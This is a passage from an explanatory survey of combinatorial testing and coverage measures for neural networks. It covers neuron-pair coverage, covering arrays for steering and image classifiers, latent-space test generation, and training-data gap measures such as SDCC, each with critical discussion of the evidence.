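The failures were concentrated in the tests for later layers. Judging from the averages, in the first network under 1% of the tests failed for layer 1, about 5% for layer 2 and about half for layer 3. Higher coverage therefore went with more failures, but disturbing neurons closer to the output could equally have caused the increase.

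### The cost of counting pairs

A layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with four on/off combinations:

| Neurons in the layer | Pairs | On/off combinations of pairs | On/off combinations of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,016 | 8,064 | 333,312 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 19,800 | about 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 2 million | about 1.3 billion |
| 4,096 | 8,386,560 | about 33.5 million | about 92 billion |

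Finding inputs that cover the 33.5 million combinations takes far more computing time than storing a yes-or-no entry for each. At one second per solver run, a separate run for every combination would take more than a year, although in practice one image covers many combinations at once.

Combinatorial testing can normally handle large numbers of combinations. If a tester could set the neurons freely, then by the formula for two-valued factors, ten tests would cover all pairs of 64 neurons and 16 would cover all pairs of 4,096. But DeepCT generated an average of 4,073 tests per digit for a first layer of 64 neurons. Part of this gap comes from its method, since the smallest change that produces one combination will tend to leave most other neurons as they were. The neurons also all respond to the same image, so there may be no image that produces a given row of the ten-test array. Activation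 coverage therefore loses the main advantage of covering arrays, their small size.

In the 2018 version, Ma and colleagues call the solver's ability to handle real-world networks "a big concern". They suggest replacing the solver with a faster search, which the coverage measures would allow. Guo and colleagues also warn that large models would require a lot of computation.

### Does higher coverage go with more errors?

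The best-known criticism of neuron coverage comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues. They took two standard algorithms for adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards images for spreading activation evenly across a layer's neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for six image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three desirable properties:

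| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More images that cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions spread more evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

On average, 65% of the attacks succeeded without the extra term, and 35% succeeded with the term at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

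The drop from 65% to 35% is partly to be expected, because the algorithm had to pursue a second goal alongside causing errors. More than half of the correlations with error detection were weak, whether positive or negative. The results are therefore stronger evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide than that it does harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider it useless, and warn mainly against making it the objective when generating tests.

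Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found that earlier evidence for coverage was flawed because larger test sets tend to cover more. Researchers had added adversarial images to a test set, seen coverage rise and concluded that coverage reflects the power to find errors. In one check, 5,000 ordinary photographs scored 58.5% on a finer-grained version of neuron coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

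They then compared test sets of equal size, using nine pairings of a network with a dataset. Five of their seven measures are based on which neurons respond and how strongly, and these generally didn't track errors. When the sets contained only natural inputs, none of the seven had even a moderate positive correlation with the error rate. This last result is weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because the networks made so few errors on natural inputs that the test sets' error rates hardly differed.

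Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) partly answer this objection in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. On natural images from four datasets, the number of faults correlated with a measure of how varied the images were, but not with neuron-based coverage. The test sets therefore differed in ways that a suitable measure could detect.

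Aghababaeyan and colleagues also explain why the analogy with code coverage fails. Code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs which run the same part of a program all pass or all fail. But a network can label one image correctly and another incorrectly even when both activate the same neurons. Pairs of neurons have the same problem, because a neuron counts as "on" at any output above zero.

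### Does the criticism apply to pairs?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only single-neuron coverage, and none of Chen and colleagues' seven measures counts t-way combinations. Guo and colleagues list DeepCT among the measures that Yan and colleagues found had no link to errors in a 2024 study. But that study is the published version of Chen and colleagues' paper, and the 2020 version did not include DeepCT, so the citation is weak evidence that anyone tested coverage of neuron pairs.

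Covering pairs of neurons avoids one problem with covering single neurons, because a handful of images is much less likely to cover every pair. The reliance on adversarial images remains, however. Guo and colleagues report that, according to Li and colleagues (2019), high-coverage tests found many errors mainly because their makers had designed them as attacks. DeepCT's tests are of the same general kind. A fair trial would use equally large sets of natural images with similar single-neuron coverage and check whether the sets that cover more pairs reveal more errors.

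Supporters of coverage have responded mostly by changing what they measure. *Surprise coverage* records how far the activations for a test lie from those for the training data. It correlated at least moderately with errors in more than half of Chen and colleagues' cases when the test sets included adversarial images. NeuraL Coverage, proposed by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, still measures how neurons interact, but uses correlations between their outputs instead of on/off states. Other researchers count combinations of input features instead of neurons. Supporters can also argue that coverage is meant to broaden the range of behaviour tested as well as find more errors. Yan and colleagues did find that neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in a test set.

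The newer measures have also had mixed results. In one comparison described by Guo and colleagues, a form of surprise coverage was best at ranking misclassified images first for checking. In another, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty beat the coverage measures. Overall, they judge that covering more of a network's internal structure doesn't necessarily find more errors, and that new measures should start from the purpose of the test.

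### Transformers and language models

The survey by Guo and colleagues, which covers papers up to April 2025, lists only one coverage measure for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sekhon and colleagues published this measure, MNCOVER, in 2022. It divides the output range of each neuron in the attention layers into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach, ignoring words and word pairs that matter little to the result. It doesn't count combinations of neurons. The survey describes coverage-guided testing of GPT-type models as "largely unexplored".

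Applying DeepCT to such models would be difficult for reasons besides computing speed. Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no clear boundary between on and off and don't fit a linear solver. Each neuron produces a separate output for every word or word fragment in the text, so the tester must decide which of these outputs to combine. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface usually don't provide.

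## How can covering arrays test image models, whose inputs have no list of factors?

A tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't use neurons as factors. Pixels don't work either. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so a pairwise array would need at least 256 × 256 = 65,536 tests. Almost all of the test images would look like static, because neighbouring pixels would have unrelated values.

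The factors have to be properties that can vary while the image stays recognisable. Researchers have used as factors changes to an existing photograph, the objects in a picture, and the internal coordinates of a model that generates images.

### Changing a photograph in several ways at once

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested three networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, came from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Seven kinds of image change served as factors, with ten values each:

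| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Blur | ten filters of four types |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | 3° to 30° |
| Scale | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| Shear | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Shift | 10 to 100 in both directions |

The procedure had four steps:

1. Group the competition's 5,614 test images by steering angle and pick one at random from each of the 19 groups that contain any.
2. Apply each of the 70 changes to the image on its own. Keep a change only if it moves every network's predicted angle by at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°.
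3. Build a pairwise array from the remaining changes.
4. Apply each row of the array to the image and run the networks on the result.

Between 16 and 50 changes remained per image. The 19 arrays had between 33 and 126 tests each, and 2,046 in total. Nine of the arrays had 121 tests, which is 11 × 11, so each factor probably had an "unchanged" value as well as its ten settings.

Nobody knows the correct steering angle for a photograph that has been rotated, stretched and brightened, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues used two rules to decide whether a test passed. The first assumes that the correct angle hasn't changed, so a test fails if a network's prediction has moved by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, Rambo passed every test on eight of the 19 images. Autumn failed more than half of the tests on six images, and Chauffeur on seven.

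The second rule makes no assumption about the correct angle. A test fails if the highest and lowest of the three predictions differ by more than the threshold. Adding up the results for all 19 images gives:

| Threshold | Failed tests (of 2,046) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (2.5°) | 1,732 | 85% |
| 0.2 (5°) | 1,186 | 58% |
| 0.3 (7.5°) | 662 | 32% |

The alterations may not explain all of these failures, because the networks' predictions also differ on unaltered images. For the one image whose original predictions Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, the three networks gave −0.76, −0.62 and −0.83. The largest gap is 0.21, so this image would fail at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 even unaltered.

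The first rule gives better evidence about combinations. Step 2 had removed every change that moved a prediction by more than 0.1 on its own, so any failure at that threshold needed at least two changes. Those changes didn't have to interact, though, because two changes that each move the angle by 0.06 in the same direction add up to 0.12. The rows could apply up to seven changes at once, so the results don't show how many changes a failure needed.

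Step 2 has its own flaw, because it uses the networks under test to decide which changes are fair. It discards a change that confuses a network even if a person could still see the road clearly. It can also keep changes that it should discard. Rotations of 24° and 27° failed the check on all 19 images, but 30° isn't on the list of changes that failed everywhere. The larger rotation must therefore have passed on at least one image, even though tilting a photograph further doesn't make it more realistic.

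*Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021), a short follow-up, compared these tests with the same number of images from DeepTest, another tool that transforms photographs. The combinatorial tests activated more neurons on almost every image. But neuron coverage tracks errors poorly, so this result is weak evidence about which tests are better at finding failures. The paper left a comparison with random testing to future work.

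### Combining the objects in a picture

A *multi-label classifier* lists every kind of object it recognises in an image, such as "person, bicycle, dog". Some objects often appear together in the training photographs, and a classifier may rely on these combinations. It might report a person whenever an image contains a bicycle, or miss a sofa next to a boat.

Here the labels themselves can be the factors, each with the values "present" and "absent". LV-CIT, the method in GIST-NJU's *A Combinatorial Interaction Testing Method for Multi-Label Image Classifier*, works this way. GIST-NJU is a group at Nanjing University, and it presented the method in 2024. The tests use the object categories of two standard photograph collections, VOC (20 categories) and COCO (80):

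1. Build a covering array in which no row has more than a set number of labels present.
2. Use an image segmentation model to cut individual objects out of the photographs.
3. Keep the cut-outs that the classifiers label correctly. A person then checks that each object is complete, easy to recognise and alone in its image.
4. For each row, combine cut-outs of the required objects into one picture.
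5. Run the classifier on the picture and compare its labels with the row.

This avoids the main difficulty of the steering study because the tester knows the right answer for every picture. The check in step 3 also makes it unlikely that a failure comes from one object that is hard to recognise by itself.

The limit on the number of objects makes the arrays much larger. By the formula for two-valued factors, ten tests are enough to cover all pairs of 80 labels, but each picture would contain about 40 objects. If the limit is four objects, a picture shows at most six pairs, so covering all 3,160 pairs of labels takes at least 527 pictures. With a limit, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of labels instead of with its logarithm.

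The composite pictures are also artificial. A pasted object can have the wrong size, lighting or surroundings for the scene, and a classifier may fail for that reason rather than because of the combination. GIST-NJU uses randomly chosen VOC and COCO photographs as its random baseline, alongside tests from *ATOM*, an earlier tool by Hu, Wu and colleagues. A difference in failure rates between composites and real photographs could therefore come from the choice of labels or from the pasting. Composites made from the same cut-outs with randomly chosen labels would separate these two effects.

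### Learning the factors from the images

Someone has to write down the image changes or labels in advance, but many image properties, such as handwriting style, are hard to list. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) instead uses a generative model to find the factors.

They use a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder uses that list to approximate the original image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the numbers, taken over all training images, towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, decoding numbers drawn from this distribution produces new images. The space of all such lists is the *latent space*, and each position in the list is a latent dimension.

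Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a set of simple shapes drawn on a grid of 4,096 pixels. They trained an autoencoder with six latent dimensions. Changing one dimension moved the shape sideways, and others controlled its vertical position, size, rotation and type. The sixth had no visible effect, so a tester can leave it out.

Each remaining dimension becomes a factor, and its values are intervals that are all equally probable under the normal distribution. With four intervals, the boundaries lie at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and each interval contains a quarter of the probability. Input Distribution Coverage then scores an existing test set as follows:

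1. A separate detector removes images that don't resemble the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining image into latent coordinates.
3. The tester notes which interval each coordinate falls into.
4. The score is the share of feasible t-way combinations of intervals that appear in the test set.

The first step prevents testers from raising the score by adding unrealistic images, a common problem with neuron coverage. Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher scores contained more inputs that revealed failures.

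### Generating common and rare images

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that reverses this process. The tool builds a covering array over the intervals, picks a point in latent space for each row, and decodes the point into a test image.

It can also restrict the tests to common or rare images by means of a *radial constraint*. If each latent coordinate z follows a standard normal distribution, most points lie within a certain range of distances from the origin. With nine dimensions, for example, 99% of them lie between about 1.3 and 4.9. Points much farther out are rare, and so are points much closer in. The tester picks a range of probabilities, converts it into an inner and an outer radius, and requires

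r_inner² ≤ z₁² + z₂² + … + z_k² ≤ r_outer².

The paper gives an example with two dimensions, each split into four intervals, which makes 16 rectangles. The tester wants rare points in a ring between radii 2.90 and 3.26. The four rectangles around the origin don't reach the ring, so the generator treats these combinations as forbidden, like subscript with superscript in a word processor. Other rectangles only partly overlap the ring, and a random point in one of them may miss it. A constraint solver therefore finds a point in both the rectangle and the ring, such as (−0.2, 3.0), whose distance from the origin is 3.01. For rare images, the tool builds a second array for points unusually close to the origin.

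Most of the experiments used 20 intervals per dimension and strength 3, which takes at least 20³ = 8,000 tests. The arrays for common images ranged from 13,504 tests for eight dimensions to 29,702 for 30. Building an array is slow, but it doesn't depend on what the images show, so the same array works for any autoencoder with the same number of dimensions. Reordering its columns gives another valid array with different tests.

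Dola and colleagues counted a test as failed when two networks trained on the same data disagreed. Classifiers disagreed if they chose different labels. Networks that output an angle disagreed if their angles had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

The next table compares images from the most common 99% of the latent distribution with images from a band that contains only about one in 10,000:

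| Images | Latent dimensions | Failures, common images | Failures, rare images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9 | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 12 | 4,341 of 17,777 (24%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 30 | 5,537 of 29,702 (19%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (25%) |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 1,739 of 13,504 (13%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17%) |
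| Simulated roads (Udacity) | 23 | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become more frequent as images become rarer. This holds for four of the five datasets, but the increase is large only for the digits.

### Comparisons with random sampling and search

The random baseline drew points from the latent space until they covered every 3-way combination or an hour had passed. For common images, it reached full coverage after 97,000 to 100,000 tests, 3.3 to 7.2 times as many as CIT4DNN needed, and took seven to ten times as long.

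For rare images, the difference was much larger. CIT4DNN finished in one to eight minutes. Random sampling ran out of time after drawing 543 million to 1.7 billion points, with coverage between 85% and 97%. It kept only about one draw in 10,000, because the rest fell outside the target band.

This makes random sampling look worse than it needs to be. In a standard normal distribution, a point's direction from the origin is independent of its distance, so a tester can pick a random direction and then a distance within the band, without wasting any draws. The array would still cover more combinations per test. For the digits, 158,000 random points inside the band covered 88% of the combinations, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100.

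Neither comparison included a count of failures. Dola and colleagues compared covering arrays with random sampling only on coverage, number of tests and time, so their results can't show whether covering arrays expose more errors than random latent points.

For common images, the difference between the covering array and random tests is probably small. The intervals are equally probable, so a random point is equally likely to fall into any interval of a dimension, much like a row of the array. By the formula for random rows, 14,658 random tests would cover about 84% of the 3-way combinations for the digits, and 29,702 would cover about 98% for the house numbers. The array can improve on random tests only by covering the remaining combinations, about 16% for the digits and 2% for the house numbers.

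The comparison with SINVAD did count failures. SINVAD is a search-based tool that moves through the latent space of an autoencoder towards inputs on which a classifier is likely to change its answer. According to the introduction of the CIT4DNN paper, CIT4DNN achieved 9 times SINVAD's coverage and found 6.5 times as many failures in a ninetieth of the time. The evaluation gives different figures for common images: five times the coverage, more failures on two of three datasets, and more than 140 times the speed.

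The exception was the digits, where SINVAD found 842 failures and CIT4DNN found 671. Reordering the array's columns to produce a second set of tests raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 in 50 seconds, compared with SINVAD's five hours. For rare images, CIT4DNN had more than 50 times SINVAD's coverage and failures on every dataset, but SINVAD isn't designed to target rare images.

CIT4DNN is much faster than SINVAD. But each tool ran until it reached full coverage or five hours had passed, so the experiment doesn't compare them at equal numbers of tests.

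Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, did make such a comparison. Dwyer had also worked on CIT4DNN. Their tool, LATTE, starts from a real image and picks a second one from a different class. It encodes both, moves the first three tenths of the way towards the second in latent space, and decodes the result. Each tool generated 10,000 images, and a failure was again a disagreement between two networks:

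| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| House numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

With equal numbers of tests, the covering array found about three to four times as many failures as SINVAD. LATTE found about two to four times as many as the covering array. LATTE's failures were also more varied, with more distinct pairs of confused labels even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each tool. Spreading tests evenly over the latent space therefore didn't produce the widest range of errors.

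The 10,000-test budget put CIT4DNN at some disadvantage because it was too small to complete any of the 3-way arrays described above. The tools also used different generative models, and Duan and colleagues say that the results compare whole testing pipelines rather than search strategies alone. They didn't include random latent points in the comparison.

### Is a disagreement really an error?

LATTE moves an image towards another class. Some shapes between a 4 and a 9 look like a 4 to some people and a 9 to others, so when two networks disagree about such a shape, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Duan and colleagues found that beyond the halfway point, images resembled the second class more than the original, so they stop earlier. LATTE's images also drifted less from their originals than SINVAD's did, but the drift comparison came from a separate experiment with single networks,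 which did not include CIT4DNN.

CIT4DNN's images don't start from a labelled original at all, so disagreement is the only evidence of an error. A simple calculation suggests that many of these disagreements may concern unclear images. When two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong, provided that the image has a single correct label. On such images, their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The next table makes this comparison, using the networks' accuracy on the original test images:

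| Images | Error rates on real images | Highest possible disagreement on real images | Disagreement on common generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95% and 1.47% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Clothing | 6.42% and 7.74% | 14.2% | 24.4% |
| House numbers | 4.00% and 4.33% | 8.3% | 18.6% |

The generated images are supposed to represent 99% of the training distribution, but the networks disagree about them far more often than they could about real ones. The generator may be producing clear images of kinds that the test set lacks, blurred or ambiguous images that have no correct label, or both. Asking people to label a sample of the failures would show which kind causes more of them.

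Dola and colleagues checked realism by inspecting samples by eye and using standard measures of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Images from the covering array scored about as well as random images from the same autoencoder, so the array itself didn't make the images less realistic. The quality of the autoencoder is still a limit. For the best autoencoders, the share of real test images with at least one generated image nearby was 90% for the runways and 75% for the digits, but only 27% for the simulated roads.

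These checks covered only common images. The rise in failures among rare images could therefore be partly because those images are less realistic, since the autoencoder saw few training examples like them. Dola and colleagues expect images too far from the centre to stop resembling the training data, and they plan to study where that happens.

Checking for disagreement can also miss real errors. If both networks label a 7 as a 1, the test passes. Networks trained on the same data may well share such mistakes.

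### What does a latent dimension mean?

A failure with dimension 3 in interval 17 and dimension 8 in interval 2 gives the tester less idea of what to investigate than a steering network's failure on a bright, rotated image. The dSprites example yielded five neat properties partly because the dataset's creators had built the images from exactly those five. For ordinary datasets, Dola and colleagues note that no method can accurately count or identify the features in a latent space. One dimension may mix several visible properties, and one property may depend on several dimensions.

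This also weakens the covering array's guarantee, which applies only to combinations of its own values that always cause a failure. A standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so it doesn't single out any set of axes. Suppose slanted, thick digits confuse a classifier, but slant and thickness each depend on four dimensions. Covering every set of three dimensions then doesn't guarantee a test with a digit that is both slanted and thick.

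Even so, latent coverage produces variety that people can recognise. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a search tool that spreads its tests over features chosen by people, such as luminosity and orientation for handwritten digits. CIT4DNN's common and rare images together covered more of the possible combinations of these features, although CIT4DNN had no information about them and ran for under two minutes, compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 and then to 3 increased the variety each time, but this also added tests, which would increase variety even if they were chosen at random.

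## Can missing combinations in the training data predict where a model fails?

A tester can also use combinatorial ideas without generating tests, by comparing the combinations in a model's training data with those that will occur in use. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives the example of a driving simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but never snow under sunny skies.

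Missing combinations can lead a model to learn the wrong feature. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead. Its training photographs lacked combinations such as a husky in snow, so the background predicted the label as well as the animal did.

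### Measuring the gap between two datasets

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for comparing datasets, called *set difference combinatorial coverage* (SDCC). If S is the training data (the source) and T is the data the model will meet (the target), then

SDCC = (t-way combinations that appear in T but not in S) ÷ (t-way combinations that appear in T).

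A high SDCC means poor coverage, despite the name. A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination in the target, and 1 means they contain none. SDCC divides by the number of combinations that occur in the target, whereas ordinary t-way coverage divides by the number of all allowed combinations.

Suppose a model learns to find vehicles in aerial photographs. Each photograph comes with *metadata*, recorded information such as the season, the time of day and the terrain:

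| Dataset | Season | Time | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | summer | day | forest |
| Training | summer | night | desert |
| Training | winter | day | desert |
| Target | summer | day | forest |
| Target | winter | day | forest |
| Target | winter | night | desert |

The target photographs contain eight different pairs. Two of them, winter with forest and winter with night, never appear in training, so SDCC is 2/8, or 25%. Checking one factor at a time would reveal no gap, because all six individual values appear in the training data.

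SDCC depends on the direction of the comparison. Three of the nine training pairs are missing from the target, so the reverse SDCC is 33%. SDCC does not depend on how often a pair appears. Adding a thousand photographs of forests on summer days to the training set would leave the original SDCC at 25%, while adding a single photograph of a forest on a winter day would cut it to 12.5%.

### Moving a model across California

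Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with *transfer learning*, in which a model trained on one dataset is used on another. The task was to decide whether a small satellite image showed a plane. One dataset had 21,151 images from Southern California, and the other had 10,849 from Northern California.

The images had almost no metadata, so the researchers calculated 12 colour statistics for each one, such as average red and variance in brightness, and divided each statistic into three bands (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021, *ATTL*). They counted only pairs of a colour band and a label ("plane" or "no plane"), which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

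| | Trained on South, used on North | Trained on North, used on South |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the target | 67 | 60 |
| Missing from training | 8 | 1 |
| SDCC | 12% | 2% |
| Accuracy | fell from 98% to 92.2% | no drop |

The model trained on about twice as much data transferred worse. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that SDCC could have predicted this. But the evidence is a single pair of datasets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the worse direction of transfer.

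The missing pairs also can't directly explain most of the errors. Ahamed and colleagues found fewer than 100 Northern images that contained a missing pair. At 92.2% accuracy, the model made about 850 errors on the Northern images, some 630 more than it would have made at 98%. Even if it had failed on every image with a missing pair, those images would account for less than a sixth of the extra errors. In this experiment, SDCC was at best a sign that the two regions differed.

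### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a larger experiment on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They described every image by four factors:

- the digit itself
- whether it contains a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9)
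- how much ink it has, in four bands
- its region in the latent space of an autoencoder, which they reduced to two dimensions and divided into 25 squares

An image counts as covered if all six of its pairs appear in the training data, and as uncovered if at least one doesn't.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
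|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues report that SDCC correlates with test error, but the correlation is with the share of training pairs missing from the test data (fourth column). The third column stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 95% to 17%, although it should rise if unfamiliar combinations caused the failures. The correlation is also based on only a few rotation angles, and anything that changes steadily with rotation would correlate with test error.

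The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images at the same rotation. Accuracy was lower on uncovered images at every angle, by 31 percentage points at 45°. But covered images still accounted for most of the errors, from over 90% at 15° to about 65% at 90°. At 90°, the network misclassified 79% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training. Full coverage offered little protection because the list of factors didn't include orientation.

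A simpler possible explanation for the gap between covered and uncovered images is that missing pairs mainly identify images that resemble the wrong digit. For example, the pair "digit 4, region 17" is missing if no upright 4 falls in region 17. A rotated 4 that lands there may be surrounded by upright 7s, so a network could understandably misclassify it as a 7.

Cody and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which an image counts as uncovered if its region contains any uncovered image. The gap at 45° shrank to 16 points, and at 75° and 90° the uncovered images did slightly better than the covered ones. They conclude that the exact combination matters more than the region alone. That may be right, but the exact combination includes the correct answer, which a tester doesn't have for unlabelled images. The region was also necessary, since early trials without it showed no correlation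 between coverage and error.

Li and colleagues found no link between errors on natural inputs and coverage of the neurons inside a network. Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation, but they measured coverage of input properties instead, and digits turned on their side are hardly natural inputs. Their experiment shows that combinations of input properties can identify difficult images in one small dataset, provided that at least one of the properties changes when the digits are rotated. It gives little idea of how well this would work for street scenes or text, where many more properties vary at once.

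### Does filling the gaps help?

If missing combinations cause failures, adding them to the training data should reduce failures. Ahamed and colleagues added every Northern image with a missing combination to the Southern training data, retrained the model and tested it on the remaining Northern images. For comparison, they added equal numbers of randomly chosen Northern images. Accuracies are averages of three training runs:

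| Combinations counted | Images added | Accuracy, chosen by gaps | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-way, with label | 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 3-way, all | 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 4-way, with label | 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 4-way, all | 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 5-way, with label | 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Retraining on 395 images chosen because they contained missing combinations gave better results than retraining on 879 images chosen at random. However, Ahamed and colleagues point out that the two models had different test sets. Choosing by missing combinations removed all the images with those combinations from the test set, while choosing at random left most of them in. If the two models were equally accurate on all other images, the different test sets could explain the whole difference in the 395-image row only if the randomly retrained model got nearly half of the images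 with missing combinations wrong. So either the chosen images taught the model more, or they were very hard. Ahamed and colleagues suggest keeping some of them in the test set, which would help show which explanation is right.

The MNIST results are less encouraging. Cody and colleagues further trained the network, which had learned upright digits, on digits rotated by 60° or more. Training on only uncovered images did not improve the network, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample lowered accuracy. Mixing in images chosen by the looser rule helped. They suspect that the strictly uncovered images are edge cases that distort what the network learns about ordinary images.

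Another trial compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15° with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On test digits at 30°, 45° and 60°, the second network had far fewer uncovered images and classified about 85% of them all correctly, compared with 73% for the first. But the second network also had more training data, including digits at one of the test angles, so better coverage may explain little of the difference.

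Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, tested the idea on *active learning*, which means choosing the unlabelled examples that are most worth labelling. They scored each example by the combinations it would add to the labelled data, from single values up to 6-way combinations, with a weight of 1/t for each t-way combination. They used six public datasets with 414 to 28,066 rows and four to nine features. One kind of model, a random forest, guided the selection. Two other kinds then reused the same labelled examples. The table gives median scores on a scale from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 1 for the best:

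| Selection method | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Missing combinations | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty × missing combinations | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty of a committee of models | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Choosing examples only for combinations missing from the training data did worse than random choice for two of the three models. Multiplying the missing-combination score by the model's uncertainty worked much better than using either alone, perhaps because it favoured examples that were both new and informative. But the scale exaggerates the differences. Where switching to another model clearly improved performance, the combined method beat random choice by 0.1% to 6.3%.

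### Absent, rare or simply difficult?

A combination may be missing from the training data because it is rare. A combination that occurs in 1 in 10,000 images has a 37% chance of being absent from a random training set of 10,000 images. Rare conditions are often also difficult. A plane in fog at dusk is hard to see, and a model might miss it even after training on hundreds of such images. Images with missing combinations can also differ from the training data in ways that nobody recorded, such as being taken with a different camera.

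To separate these explanations, a researcher can take a combination that is present in the data, remove it and retrain. The same test images then show what its absence does, because their difficulty hasn't changed. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a systematic version of this experiment:

1. Build a test set that contains every combination.
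2. Build a training set that leaves out one combination, while keeping its size and all training settings the same.
3. Train a new model and compare its results on test images with and without that combination.
4. Repeat this for every other combination.

So each test image is covered for some models and uncovered for others. Lanus, Lee and Freeman applied the design to *RarePlanes*, CosmiQ Works' collection of 253 satellite scenes from 112 locations, in which people had marked 14,700 aircraft. The next table gives p-values, the probability of an effect at least as large if leaving out combinations with a given factor made no difference. *Precision* is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and *recall* is the share of real aircraft that the model finds.

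| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (such as desert or forest) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Camera angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

A control analysis found no significant effect, with p-values between 0.42 and 0.90. The results are the best evidence that combinations missing from the training data can themselves reduce performance, and they also indicate that some factors matter much more than others. A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, which only biome and hour of day achieve. The p-values don't measure how much performance fell. Leaving out a biome may also leave out particular airfields, so part of the drop could come from unfamiliar places.

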